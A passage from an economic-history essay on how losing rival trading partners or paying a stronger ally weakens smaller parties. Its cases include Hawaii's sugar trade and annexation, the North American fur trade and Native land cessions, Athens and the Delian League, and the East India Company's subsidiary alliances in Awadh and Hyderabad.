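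Prosperity returned, but the treaty could by then be ended on a year's notice, so Congress or a president could still take the exemption away. Annexation would secure the planters' access to the American market. It would not restore the control that Native Hawaiians had lost, and by Somerville's figures more than half of them signed a petition against it. Congress annexed the islands in July 1898, during the Spanish-American War, which had made them more valuable to the American military. Even the planters lost something, because American law ended the contracts that had bound their workers.

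We can't tell whether Hawaii as a whole ended up worse off than if it had never dealt with the United States, as the small country does in McLaren's example. Somerville reports that Hawaii's average income roughly equalled that of the United States by 1940, so by that measure the islands probably did better than they would have alone. But the kingdom lost its independence, and the average doesn't show who received the income or what the change meant for Native Hawaiians.

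### Was the tariff aimed at Hawaii?

Castle thinks the McKinley Tariff came almost entirely from American domestic politics, though some historians suspect that the United States designed it to undermine the kingdom. William McKinley, then a congressman, had promised western voters cheaper sugar. Blaine wanted to use duty-free sugar to get Latin American countries to lower their tariffs on American goods, and Republicans feared losing farmers' votes in the coming election. Hawaii hardly came up in the debate. The tariff of 1894, which helped the new republic, also owed more to Louisiana's sugar planters than to any plan for the islands.

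This argument persuasively explains why Congress acted in 1890. It also suggests that "opportunistically", La Croix and Grandy's word for the tariff, is too strong if it implies a plan. The argument does less to excuse American policy as a whole, because the United States had already used the renewal to get Pearl Harbor, and Blaine tried to use the depression that followed the tariff to get much more.

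Hawaii was vulnerable even if the United States meant it no harm. Congress could push the islands into a depression while thinking about Cuba and voters in the West, and the kingdom had no vote in Congress and no comparable market to turn to.

### Measuring dependence on one buyer

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) gave a general account of this kind of power, which he called the "influence effect" of trade. A country gains influence over a trading partner when the partner would struggle to do without the trade or redirect it. A large country has an advantage because the same shipments make up a much bigger share of a small partner's trade than of its own. By the late 1930s, for example, Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these were only a percent or two of German imports.

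Hirschman thought Nazi Germany had built such dependence deliberately. He also expected exporters in the small country to press their government to stay on good terms with the buyer, as Hawaii's planters did. But a country can have this influence without having planned it. A 2026 article on interest.co.nz argues that President Trump used Hirschman's influence effect in recent tariff disputes, but that he had inherited the large American market that made it possible.

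Hirschman measured how far a country's trade depends on a few partners by squaring each partner's percentage share, adding the squares and taking the square root. A country that sells everything to one buyer scores 100. One that sells equal amounts to four buyers scores 50, and one with a 90 to 10 split between two buyers scores about 91. The index measures concentration, but not how easily the country could find another buyer. A seller of wheat and a seller of specialised machine parts could get the same score, although wheat is much easier to sell elsewhere. McLaren's main criticism is that Hirschman never recognised how much his argument depends on irreversible investments.

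*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates how much countries depend on trade with each other. It uses data on 50 industries in 80 economies to simulate cutting off trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of countries. Firms in the simulation could partly replace lost suppliers and customers, but prices stayed fixed. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of their economies. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity if trade with the United States stopped, while the United States would lose about 1 per cent or less. Which country ran a trade surplus with the other made almost no difference. These are estimates of short-run losses, and countries could probably replace more of the lost trade over several years.

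In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) measured how unequally pairs of countries depended on each other's exports between 2001 and 2021, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They compared this with records of 19 million diplomatic and other political events. When the inequality within a pair rose by one standard deviation, contacts such as requests, negotiations and threats rose by 38 per cent on average in the following year. Countries also bought less from a partner after an election in that country worsened relations, which suggests that governments try to limit their dependence when they expect trouble.

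More contact doesn't show that the stronger country got its way, and Liu and Yang say they could not assess the outcomes. The economist Matteo Iacoviello also questions the measure of contact in his *Discussion of “International Power” by Ernest Liu and David Yang*. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, the measure jumped both when they made an arms deal and when Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

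*International Friends and Enemies*, by Kleinman, Liu and Redding, studies something closer to the political change that Hirschman expected. It uses China's entry into the world economy and the falling cost of air travel to separate the effect of trade from the effect of existing friendships, and finds that countries moved politically towards partners they had come to depend on more economically. A country may do this because it fears losing the trade or because its interests have changed. The planters in Hawaii had both reasons, but most Native Hawaiians opposed the move towards the United States.

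## Loss of rival partners: the North American fur trade

Unlike Hawaii's planters, who could get a high price for their sugar in only one country, many Native nations in North America had at least two European partners to choose from. For nearly a century before 1763, the French and English competed for their furs and their help in war.

Suppose a bundle of furs is worth 12 to an English trader and 4 to the hunters, who could keep it for clothing. If the hunters have no other buyer, Nash's rule splits the gain of 8 evenly, so they are paid 8. If a French trader would pay 10, the English trader has to pay at least 10, and splitting the remaining gain of 2 brings the price to 11. The French trader's offer raises the price by 3 even if the hunters never sell to him, and they lose that increase if he leaves.

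### What each side supplied

European hatters wanted beaver because its soft underfur makes a strong, waterproof felt. By the end of the seventeenth century Russian supplies were dwindling, so hatters turned to North America. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis have studied this trade using the records of the Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm that ran trading posts on the shores of Hudson Bay. Native people hunted the beaver, prepared the pelts and brought them to the posts by canoe.

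They also improved some pelts by wearing them. After a year or more of wear, the long outer hairs fell out and the rest was easier to turn into felt. From 1713 to 1726, worn pelts sold in Britain for an average of 6.6 shillings and fresh ones for 5.5. Hatters then adopted a chemical treatment that did the same job, and from 1730 fresh pelts were nearly always worth more. The treatment replaced this service, but hatters still needed the hunters to supply pelts.

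Europeans at the posts also relied on Native people for fish and fowl. The French, whom British colonists greatly outnumbered, needed Native guides in the interior and Native allies in war.

Native traders at York Factory, the Company's largest post, spent 44 per cent of their fur income in 1740 on guns, ammunition and other tools. Another 9 per cent went on household goods such as kettles and blankets, 24 per cent on tobacco and alcohol, and 23 per cent on cloth and other luxuries. The alcohol came to at most ten small drinks a year for each adult in the region. Carlos and Lewis's *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010) found that the hunters ate better than English workers of the time but had poorer housing and fewer luxuries.

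*The Indian and the Fur Trade*, a review of the historical literature, notes that the historian E. E. Rich assumed superior European goods made Native people dependent. Carlos and Lewis (2001) show in *Agents of their Own Desires* that the Company's own letters give reason to doubt this. Hatchets with small cracks broke in the cold, so hunters inspected them and refused the bad ones. In 1739 the trader James Isham sent London a list of 19 unsatisfactory goods, including kettles with weak handles and rings too wide for most women's fingers. The directors raised what they paid gunsmiths, hoping to get better guns.

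The hunters could be this demanding because they could live well without the trade. By Carlos and Lewis's estimate, at least three quarters of Native labour in the region still went into hunting, gathering and other work outside it. The Company also couldn't force anyone to come to its posts, because York Factory's trading area covered almost a million square kilometres and, by rough estimates, had only 8,600 people.

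### What the French traders were worth to the hunters

The Company valued everything in "made beaver", a unit equal to one prime beaver pelt. In 1730 hunters brought York Factory furs officially valued at 47,656 made beaver and received goods and gifts officially valued at 33,734, or 70.8 per cent as much. Changes in this percentage show how the hunters' terms of trade changed, but the percentage itself does not show that the Company cheated them, because the Company set the official values.

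At Fort Albany, another of the Company's posts, the figure stayed near 70 from 1713 to 1731. The average price of a beaver pelt in London rose by about half, from 5.3 shillings in 1713–1722 to 8.2 in 1728–1731, but the hunters got none of this increase. In 1732 the French trader La Vérendrye entered the region, and the figure at Fort Albany jumped to 81. At York Factory the figure stayed near 70 until 1738, when he set up a post in that area, and reached 115 by the early 1750s.

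Fur prices in London kept rising after 1738, and Carlos and Lewis think both the higher prices and the French competition improved the hunters' terms. But London prices alone don't easily explain the timing, because the two posts sold in the same London market, yet the hunters' terms improved six years apart, at each post when a rival arrived.

Competition also changed how the Company treated complaints. While it had the trade to itself, it tried to win customers with better goods. Once it had to pay more for furs, the directors began to blame the hunters for burst guns and call them fickle. The hunters could ignore this because they could sell to the French.

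### Fewer beaver

The higher prices led to a decline in beaver that no single hunter could prevent. York Factory took in an average of 34,300 beaver pelts a year from 1740 to 1743, 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s. Fort Albany took in almost 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, but only 3,600 in 1770. Some hunters were selling to the French instead, so these figures probably exaggerate the decline.

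To estimate the number of animals, Carlos and Lewis used a standard equation for a hunted population:

yearly change = aX − bX² − H.

Here X is the number of beaver, H is the number killed, a is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and b reflects how crowding slows that growth. Hunters can take the most beaver year after year when the population is half of what the land could support. In the simulations, the beaver population stayed near that level until the 1730s and then fell to about half that level. The equation implies that hunters could then take only three quarters of the earlier maximum each year without reducing the population further.

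Custom made it hard to conserve the beaver. People could stop outsiders from taking furs on their land for trade, but had to let them kill beaver for food. This rule protected everyone from starvation in a harsh country, but it also meant that if a family spared its beaver, someone else might eat them. So when French and English traders bid up the price of furs, hunters got better terms for a generation but depleted the beaver their trade depended on.

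### The middle ground

Around the Great Lakes, the French wanted allies as much as furs. *The Middle Ground* (White, 1991) describes a world that Native villagers and Europeans built there between 1650 and 1815. Many of the villagers were refugees from Iroquois attacks. The villagers called the French governor Onontio and regarded him as a father, and they expected a father to give presents and settle quarrels more than give orders.

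White uses "middle ground" to mean more than compromise, because each side also tried to justify what it wanted by the other's values, as it understood them. Each often misunderstood those values, but a misunderstanding could become a shared custom if both sides found it useful. White thinks a middle ground on this scale can arise only when a state faces a stateless people, power is roughly balanced, each side needs something the other has, and neither can get its way by force. He writes that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

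The French had the most influence when they gave goods freely and made peace between villages, and they lost influence when they used force. French officials often resented this diplomacy, which one of them, Bougainville, called "eternal little detail". They kept doing it because a neglected village could trade with the British or stop fighting for France.

Native nations used this rivalry deliberately. In the 1690s the Iroquois fought a disastrous war against France with little help from their English friends. In 1701 they promised to stay neutral between the two empires, and went on dealing with both. Fifty years later the Seneca leader Tanaghrisson angrily rejected a French claim to the Ohio country. "What Right has Onontio to our Lands?" he asked, in a reply quoted in *Is It Not Our Land?* (Brown, 1996), and he told the French to go home. Three years later he fought against them beside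 George Washington.

### After the French left

Britain conquered Canada in 1760, and France gave up its claims there in 1763. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, no longer had to compete with the French, so he cut back on presents and restricted the supply of gunpowder, which villages needed for hunting. In 1763 Native forces, including followers of the Odawa leader Pontiac, captured most of the smaller British forts in the region. Britain recalled Amherst and resumed giving presents. It also barred colonists from settling west of the Appalachians, but many did anyway. White calls this outcome a "restoration" of the middle ground.

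Losing France as a partner quickly hurt the nations of the Great Lakes, but they still had leverage because they could make a war too expensive for Britain. Twenty years later they had a choice of partners again. The new United States claimed their land, while the British in Canada wanted them as allies against the Americans.

Farther north, merchants from Montreal took over the French trade and later formed the North West Company, which competed with the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821. Hunters there lost their rival buyer nearly sixty years after France's defeat, and the merged company had most of the region to itself until the late 1840s. The historian Theodore Binnema, whom Daily Kos quotes in *Indians 101*, writes that the company closed posts, offered fewer kinds of goods and "drove a harder bargain". According to *The Hudson's Bay Company's Monopoly (1821-1850)*,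 hunters may have paid too much for their goods in these years, but violence between traders and the use of alcohol in trade declined.

George Simpson, who governed the Company's northern territories, wrote in 1822 that Native people would have to be ruled firmly and made dependent on the Company. The way the Company paid them helped make them dependent. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* explains that hunters received credit they could spend only at the post where they sold their furs. The Company did not begin to pay cash until the late nineteenth century, when railways brought rival traders closer.

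### Debt as a way to get land

American officials wanted land more than furs. President Thomas Jefferson set out his policy in a private letter, *To Governor William H. Harrison* (27 February 1803). Harrison governed the Indiana Territory and negotiated treaties there. Jefferson wrote that game was becoming scarce, so Native people should take up farming. He expected that they would then need less land and would sell the rest to buy supplies.

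To speed this up, the government would expand its trading houses and would be pleased if "good and influential individuals" ran up debts there. He had observed that when such people owed more than they could pay, they became willing to settle the debt by giving up land. The trading houses would sell at cost. Private traders, who had to make a profit, would leave the trade, and the government would be the only remaining lender and seller.

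Jefferson was in a hurry because he expected France to take back New Orleans from Spain. He wrote that native people already felt this "like a light breeze" and that, once they hoped for French protection, they would "immediately stiffen against cessions of lands". But France sold all of Louisiana to the United States in April, before it had taken over.

Harrison followed Jefferson's letter closely in dealing with the Kaskaskia of Illinois. War and disease had reduced them to a few families, and Jefferson had suggested paying them a yearly sum, fencing some fields and promising protection. In August 1803 they gave up nearly all their land on roughly those terms. The treaty also provided $580 to buy supplies and clear their debts, but this was a small part of the deal, and the tribe's tiny numbers probably mattered more.

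Debt mattered much more in the South. In 1805 the Choctaws ceded about four million acres for $50,500, of which $48,000 went to pay debts owed to merchants and traders. Three leading chiefs also received $500 each and a yearly payment while they held office. The nation gave up land to pay debts that belonged largely to individuals. In a similar way, the kingdom of Hawaii later gave up its harbour so that its planters could keep their market.

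But the Choctaws' main creditor was a private British firm that traded through Spanish Florida, not one of Jefferson's trading houses. The private traders Jefferson had hoped to drive out also outlasted those houses, which the government closed in 1822, partly because the traders lobbied against them. Not every land purchase depended on debt, either. When Harrison bought about three million acres at Fort Wayne in 1809, he relied more on yearly payments and on divisions between the nations. The letter therefore describes one method officials used and overstates how well they controlled it.

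### Settlers and the War of 1812

Ohio had about 45,000 settlers in 1800, 231,000 in 1810 and 581,000 in 1820. Fur traders needed hunters, who in turn needed forest, but farmers wanted the forest cleared and had little use for hunters or furs. As farmers arrived, Native people lost the leverage they had gained from supplying furs.

The Shawnee leader Tecumseh tried to restore the Native nations' bargaining power by uniting those that were selling land. He argued that the land belonged to all the nations in common, so no single one could sell it. Under Emerson's theory, the weaker side should form this kind of alliance. Tecumseh also had British support, and he fought on the British side in the War of 1812 until he died in battle in 1813.

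At the peace talks, Britain first asked for a Native territory between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand. The treaty required the United States to restore the rights that Native nations had held in 1811, but Britain did nothing to enforce this. British officials kept giving presents to Native visitors from the American side for some years, but would not fight for Native land. By the early 1840s, Native nations had ceded nearly all their land in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois.

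White dates the end of the middle ground to the time when Native people could no longer force whites onto it. They lost that power partly because they lost British support, but even if Britain had kept supplying arms, it would have had trouble protecting a few thousand warriors from a state with several million people.

### How much does the loss of rivals explain?

White's critics doubt that there was much of a balance to lose. The historian Gilles Havard argues that the French already dominated the Great Lakes region and used mediation to control their allies. White replies that the customs of mediation were largely Native and that the French found them slow, expensive and frustrating. If Havard is right, the villages had less leverage than White thinks, and the French departure changed less. The evidence from Hudson Bay doesn't depend on this dispute, because it comes from the terms of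 trade at two posts.

James Merrell found no middle ground in Pennsylvania, where attempts at mediation ended in mistrust. White answers that he never claimed to describe every colony. Still, Pennsylvania's Native neighbours could also turn to the French, so having a rival partner was evidently not enough where colonists wanted the land. *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?* (Deloria, 2006) argues that the idea can apply to only a few other places, because it depends on roughly equal power, which colonists and Native peoples seldom had.

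The Comanches are an exception of another kind, because for about a century they were the stronger side. In *The Comanche Empire* (2008), the historian Pekka Hämäläinen argues that from the mid-eighteenth century they dominated the southern plains, many of their neighbours, and much of the Spanish and later Mexican frontier. They traded horses and bison products, raided ranches, and accepted presents from Spanish officials who wanted peace. When the Spanish would not sell them guns, the Comanches got guns from the French and later from Americans.

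This case shows that contact with Europeans did not by itself put Native people in the weaker position. It also fits the bargaining theory, because the Comanches could choose between buyers and do great damage to a partner who offered bad terms. But in Hämäläinen's account, their decline began in the 1840s with drought and a shortage of bison, while they still had several trading partners. A people can therefore lose its leverage without first losing a rival buyer.

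Disease and migration are probably the strongest competing explanations. Epidemics had weakened many nations before they made their worst bargains. *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* reports that disease and famine struck the Prairies in 1818, three years before the fur companies merged, so we can't blame the merger for all the hardship that followed.

Comparing the two regions helps separate these causes. In the north, competition between fur buyers ended in 1821, but few settlers came, and most hunters did not sign treaties giving up their land until the 1870s or later. In Ohio, many settlers came, and Native nations lost almost everything within about fifty years. Losing a rival buyer seems to have worsened the terms of trade, while the loss of land depended much more on how many people wanted it. The two regions also differed in climate and government, so this comparison is only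 suggestive.

### What people could see at the time

Hunters knew what each trader paid, and they would have noticed that beaver were getting scarcer. It was harder to judge how well they could manage without the trade. In *Alcohol & the Fur Trade*, a letter of May 1822, Simpson reported that he had often heard hunters say they could soon go back to wearing skins, as their forefathers had. He may have exaggerated, because he was arguing that the Company should keep supplying alcohol, which he called the hunters' main reason for working so hard. If the hunters were right, they still had a fallback a year after losing the Company's rival as a buyer. Simpson described the peoples of the Plains, who still dressed entirely in skins, as bold and independent.

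Jefferson wrote that Native people must see that "we have only to shut our hand to crush them". But he told Harrison to keep the plan secret, because it was best for them to see "only the present age of their history". Tecumseh worked out the pattern anyway, and in 1810 he told Harrison in person that the Americans were buying land from one nation at a time to keep the nations apart. By then, settlers in Ohio far outnumbered all the people he hoped to unite.

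## Paying an ally for defence: Athens and the East India Company

Tecumseh's followers were too few to win, but they could still fight for themselves. A state can lose even that ability if it pays a stronger ally to do its fighting. The payments support the ally's forces while the state's own forces shrink or decay, and when the ally asks for more, the state can't refuse. This happened to most of the Greek cities that joined Athens against Persia in the fifth century BCE. It also happened in the late eighteenth century to Awadh, a kingdom in northern India that the British called Oudh.

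### The league against Persia

In 480 and 479 BCE an alliance of Greek cities drove back a Persian invasion. Many Greeks on the islands and coasts of the Aegean had been Persian subjects, and they wanted to keep fighting so that the Persians would not return. They hated the Spartan commander, Pausanias, so in 478 they chose Athens to lead them. Historians call their alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where it met and kept its treasury. According to Thucydides, in *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenians decided which cities would supply ships and which would pay money. At first the league's members were independent and made decisions together.

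Both sides seem to have gained. Athens could fight Persia with its allies' ships and money as well as its own. The cities got protection from an empire that had taxed them and made them serve in its wars, so a city that paid Athens every year may still have been better off than under Persia.

Thucydides puts the first year's payments, or tribute, at 460 talents of silver. Building a trireme, a warship with a crew of about 200, cost roughly one talent. No list of the allied ships survives. Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, estimates that the allies had to supply up to 200 and Athens perhaps 150. These figures are partly guesswork, but the allies together may have begun with more ships than Athens.

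### Why the cities stopped sending ships

Over the next thirty years nearly all the cities that had supplied ships switched to paying money. Thucydides blames the cities themselves, because their citizens didn't want to serve far from home and paid instead. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and when the cities revolted, they were always "without resources or experience for war".

Blackman offers better reasons than laziness for the cities' choice to pay money instead of supplying ships. In the 460s the league destroyed a large Persian fleet at the river Eurymedon, in what is now southern Turkey. After that Persia looked less dangerous, and campaigns were less likely to bring in enough plunder to cover their cost. Athens also began to fight other Greeks, which brought its allies little benefit. Most of the allied ships dated from around 480, and a trireme lasted little more than twenty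 years even if it escaped storms and battles. Many cities therefore had to replace most of their fleet within a few years, and a fixed yearly payment was easier to plan for.

Plutarch, who wrote about five centuries later, says that the Athenian general Cimon let allies who were reluctant to serve hand over money and empty ships instead, while other generals tried to force them. Blackman suspects that Plutarch exaggerated Cimon's part but accepts that Athens took over some of the ships.

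Each time an ally paid money instead of providing a ship, the balance could shift by two ships, because the allies had one fewer and Athens could afford one more. If the allies began with 200 ships and Athens with 150, the two sides would have been equal after only 25 such changes. But a city with ten ships could not have resisted Athens alone, so keeping them gave it little independence unless other cities kept theirs. The sugar workers in McLaren's model were in a similar position, since no single worker could protect the country by making cloth.

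The tribute could keep a large fleet at sea. *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros* (Unz 1985) estimates that a rower earned half a drachma a day, so a trireme's crew of 200 cost 100 drachmas a day. At 6,000 drachmas to the talent, that was half a talent a month. The island of Aigina, one of the largest payers, gave 30 talents a year, enough to pay the crews of 12 triremes for a five-month season.

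### Revolts and the tribute lists

The island of Naxos was the first ally to leave the league, probably around 470. The Athenians besieged it and forced it back in, and Thucydides writes that other cities later lost their independence in the same way. But Naxos does not fit his explanation well, because it probably still had its own ships. Blackman doubts that it had more than 15, so it seems to have lost because it was small and fought alone.

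Thasos, a richer island, revolted in 465 because Athens was encroaching on its mines and trading posts on the mainland. The Athenians captured 33 of its ships in battle and took the rest after a long siege. Thasos also had to tear down its city wall and pay tribute. So Athens gained ships and money from defeated allies as well as from those that had chosen to pay, which made each later revolt harder to win.

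In 454 the league moved its treasury from Delos to Athens. Plutarch mentions a proposal by the Samians to do this, so the idea may have come from an ally. The Athenians then began to carve on stone the share of the tribute that they gave to the goddess Athena. Attic Inscriptions Online's *Athenian Tribute List, 454/3 BC* translates what survives of the first list. The goddess received one sixtieth, so multiplying each entry by 60 gives a city's full payment:

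| City | Share for Athena | Full payment |
|---|---|---|
| Aigina | 3,000 drachmas | 30 talents |
| Abdera | about 1,285 drachmas | nearly 13 talents |
| Thasos | 300 drachmas | 3 talents |
| Auliatai, a small town in Asia Minor | a little over 8 drachmas | 500 drachmas |

Historians disagree about how much tribute Athens collected. Thucydides says that it averaged 600 talents a year by 431, but the tribute lists suggest at most about 390. Some scholars think that his figure includes other overseas income and the value of allied ships. Unz objects that Thucydides wrote plainly of tribute in money, and that Athens could not have fought its wars and built up its known reserves on the smaller sums.

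Several cities are also missing from the early lists. Blackman thinks some of them were still sending ships. Lewis (2013), in *The Athenian tribute-quota lists, 453–450 BC*, doubts that many were and argues that discontent was widespread. If he is right, many allies had turned against the arrangement while Persia was still an enemy.

Around 449 Athens seems to have made peace with Persia. The league no longer had its original purpose, yet the cities soon had to resume paying, and the Athenian leader Pericles spent the accumulated reserve on the Parthenon and other buildings. Thucydides reports that when war with Sparta came in 431, Pericles told the Athenians to "keep a firm hand upon their allies" because Athenian power depended on the allies' money. Six years later the Athenians decided that the tribute was too small. Their decree, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decrees about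 reassessment of tribute of the Delian League, 425/4 BC*, barred any reduction in a city's payment unless its land was too poor to support it.

### Samos keeps its fleet and loses anyway

After 450 only Samos, Chios and Lesbos regularly supplied ships. *Pericles' Responsibility for the Samian Revolt and the Peloponnesian War* (Martin, 2016) describes the revolt of Samos in 440 as the fiercest challenge the league had yet faced. The revolt grew out of a local war that Samos was winning against Miletus, another member. The Milesians complained to Athens, which sent 40 ships to Samos, replaced its government with a democracy, and took 50 men and 50 boys as hostages. Samian exiles then returned with 700 mercenaries and the support of a Persian governor, freed the hostages and revolted.

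The Samians met the Athenians with 70 ships, 20 of them transports. Pericles beat them with 44 and besieged the city. But when he took 60 ships away to look for a Persian fleet, the Samians broke out, defeated the ships he had left behind, and controlled the sea around their island for about two weeks. According to Plutarch's life of Pericles, reposted by History Weblog (2010), the Samians came very close to taking command of the sea from Athens.

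Unlike Samos, Athens could keep sending ships. Thucydides' figures add up to 160 Athenian ships over the whole campaign, plus 55 from Athens' allies Chios and Lesbos. Samos surrendered in the ninth month. It gave up its fleet, pulled down its wall, handed over hostages and agreed to repay the cost of the war, which historians usually put at about 1,200 talents.

A strong fleet gave Samos far more leverage than most allies had. The fleet would have been more useful in the 470s, when many other cities had fleets that could have joined it. By 440 the other two cities with fleets, Chios and Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, were fighting for Athens, and Athens could draw on tribute from all the cities that had given up their fleets. Mytilene later revolted, and Athens defeated it in 427. Chios revolted only in 412, after Athens had lost a huge force in Sicily.

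### The Company before it ruled

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and it came to India to ask for trading rights. The Mughal emperors ruled most of the subcontinent, and their officials could close the Company's warehouses whenever they chose. In 1686 the Company went to war with the emperor Aurangzeb. It lost, and had to ask his pardon and pay a fine before it could trade again. Both sides had reason to continue, since the Company made money by selling Indian cloth in Europe and paid for it largely in silver.

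The empire began to break up after Aurangzeb died in 1707, and its provincial governors became rulers in all but name. The English and French companies built up armies of Indian soldiers under European officers and lent them to Indian princes who were fighting one another. In 1757 the English company plotted against the nawab (ruler) of Bengal with his commander Mir Jafar and the province's leading bankers, the Jagat Seths. Much of the nawab's army stood aside at the battle of Plassey, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab in return for enormous payments. In an interview about his book *The Anarchy*, reported by Counterview (2019), the historian William Dalrymple called the support of Indian financiers a major reason for the Company's success.

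In 1764 the Company defeated the emperor and the nawab of Awadh at Buxar, and in 1765 the emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's revenue. It could now pay soldiers out of the taxes of one of the richest provinces in India.

The Company could also get other rulers to pay for its troops through what the British called subsidiary alliances. Under these, a ruler funded Company troops stationed in his territory, accepted a Company representative (the resident) at his court, and gave up independent diplomacy. This made his kingdom a client state, a formally separate state whose defence or foreign relations a stronger state controls. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, made such alliances general policy, but the Company had already been working out the terms in Awadh for a generation.

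### Awadh pays for two armies

Shuja-ud-Daula, the nawab who lost at Buxar, had to pay 50 lakh (5 million) rupees to get his kingdom back. *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801* (Basu, 1943) traces what happened next, using the Company's records and Persian chronicles. English commanders feared that Shuja would take revenge, and in 1768 they had him agree to keep no more than 35,000 soldiers, only 10,000 of them armed and trained in the English manner. In 1773 he gained the right to hire a Company brigade for 2.1 lakh (210,000) rupees a month. He used one the next year to conquer the neighbouring Rohillas, so at this stage the alliance helped him expand.

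He died in 1775, and the Company's council in Calcutta decided that the treaty had ended with his death. His son Asaf-ud-Daula got a new one on worse terms. The Company promised to defend Awadh against every enemy, but the price of a brigade rose to 2.6 lakh a month, and Asaf had to give up Benares and nearby districts, which yielded about 23 lakh a year. In 1777 the Company added a second brigade, which it called "temporary".

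Asaf tried for years to get rid of the second brigade. In 1779 he said that he couldn't afford it and that it was useless. In 1781 the Company agreed to withdraw it, but didn't. Governor-General Warren Hastings promised again in 1784, then gave way to opponents on his council. The Company's directors in London also asked for its withdrawal, but John Macpherson, the acting governor-general, talked them out of it.

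Asaf's ministers had meanwhile planned to guard the frontier with their own troops and a single Company brigade. In 1785 they began to move four battalions into place, with 3,000 men and nine guns. The battalions cost 25,000 rupees a month, whereas the second Company brigade cost 145,000 even when it stayed in its quarters. Macpherson rejected the plan and insisted that Asaf disband the battalions. He thought it too risky to rely on the nawab's army, and he also wanted Awadh to keep paying for the Company's troops.

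The rest of Asaf's army decayed, although in 1796 it still had about 55,000 infantry and 12,000 cavalry on paper, far more than the 1768 limit. Asaf had left most of these troops to local tax officials, who deducted the cost from the revenue they owed him. The officials hired fewer men than they charged for and used them to collect taxes. The resident, George Cherry, reported that the troops' muskets were useless. Since the Company's brigades kept invaders out, the officials could pocket the soldiers' pay without worrying about losing a war. Asaf was paying for two armies, but only the Company's could defend the kingdom, and he had to ask the resident before using it.

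### The price changes

The table follows Basu's figures, except for 1798. The essay *The Marquess Wellesley, K.G. in India, 1798-1805* puts that year's payment at about £750,000, or roughly 75 lakh at ten rupees to the pound.

| Date | What the Company took from Awadh |
|---|---|
| 1775 | 31 lakh a year for one brigade, and Benares |
| 1777 | About 17 lakh a year more for the second brigade |
| Nine years to 1787 | 84 lakh a year on average, including arrears and other claims |
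| 1787 | 50 lakh a year |
| 1797 | Up to 5.5 lakh a year more for two extra regiments |
| 1798 | About 75 lakh a year |
| 1801 | About half of Awadh's territory, in place of the payment |

Before 1787 the Company took much more than the price of two brigades because it kept adding claims. By 1781 Awadh was 44 lakh in arrears. The Company then billed it 26 lakh for military stores. The nawab's ministers said many of these had never arrived. They asked for a proper valuation and told the resident that if he refused, he might as well "take the country, since justice was out of the question". He passed on their complaint, and the council put it aside.

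Awadh also had to pay British officers' private claims. A Captain Sloper claimed more than 31,000 rupees for himself and his regiment. Lord Cornwallis, the new governor-general, offered to limit the claim to Sloper's own pay and the money he had advanced to soldiers actually serving. Asaf's chief minister smiled and said this would not be much of a burden, since as far as he knew the regiment consisted of an officer or two and a few orderlies.

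Cornwallis set the payment at 50 lakh in 1787 and wrote off almost two thirds of the arrears. According to a nineteenth-century history quoted in Book Excerptise, he said that the Company had extorted 34 lakh a year without justification for nine years. That amount equals the difference between the old average payment and his new figure.

Awadh came close to bankruptcy even after this cut, so the Company's charges can't have been the only cause. In 1796–97 the kingdom expected 238 lakh in revenue. Its own army took 63 lakh and Asaf's private spending 74 lakh. He kept more than a thousand elephants, and he had been paying some lenders 36 to 48 per cent interest a year.

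Basu concludes that Awadh's fall was inevitable under a despotic government in which its people had no share. This goes too far, because Shuja had ruled just as despotically and had kept a strong army. Basu also points out that Asaf would probably have lost his throne much sooner without the Company's protection. The alliance kept a careless ruler in power and removed the danger that might have made him or a successor rebuild the army.

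When Asaf died in 1797, the Company recognised his heir, then deposed him in favour of Asaf's brother Sa'adat Ali. In 1798 the new nawab agreed to the higher payment and to deal with foreign powers only through the Company. He also gave up the fort at Allahabad, which Asaf had refused to cede twelve years earlier. Asaf had nevertheless had its gates opened and told the resident that the English could take it, "but that his consent could never go with it".

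The treaty of 1798 also made the nawab pay for any troops above 13,000 that the Company judged necessary. Wellesley soon sent more, citing the danger of an Afghan invasion, and insisted on reducing the nawab's own army. Sa'adat Ali offered to abdicate, then changed his mind when he saw the terms. In November 1801, after an ultimatum, he gave up about half his territory to cover the cost of the troops. The Company annexed the rest in 1856 on the grounds of misgovernment, although Awadh had remained a loyal ally.

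### Hyderabad

The nizam, or ruler, of Hyderabad had a stronger army and a more immediate enemy when he turned to the Company. The Marathas, a confederacy of powerful states to his west, defeated him in 1795 while the Company stayed neutral. He then relied more on a large force trained by French officers. In 1798 Wellesley persuaded him to disband it and take six Company battalions instead, for about 24 lakh a year. Two years later the nizam gave the Company land he had recently won from Mysore, and the revenue from that land paid for the troops from then on.

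Hyderabad thus gave up its best soldiers at once, whereas Awadh's army had decayed over decades. It paid with recently conquered land rather than half the kingdom, and because the Company collected the revenue from that land itself, the nizam couldn't fall behind on the payments. But the Company's demands spread beyond defence. An extract from *The Company's Sword* on Cambridge Blog describes how a soldier named Madar Khan deserted to Hyderabad. The Company pressed for his return, and the dispute ended with his extradition and execution.

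### Were the rulers short-sighted?

Hyderabad and the Marathas fought on the Company's side against Tipu Sultan of Mysore in the Third Mysore War of 1790–1792. Indian rulers were still stronger together than the Company and could have united against it. Many historians have concluded that they failed to see the long-term danger.

Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior*, examined the negotiations before that war and concluded that the rulers knew what they were doing. The British parliament had limited the Company's freedom to start wars in India through Pitt's India Act of 1784. They argue that the Act changed the Company's behaviour and made its promises more believable, so its allies could reasonably use it against Mysore.

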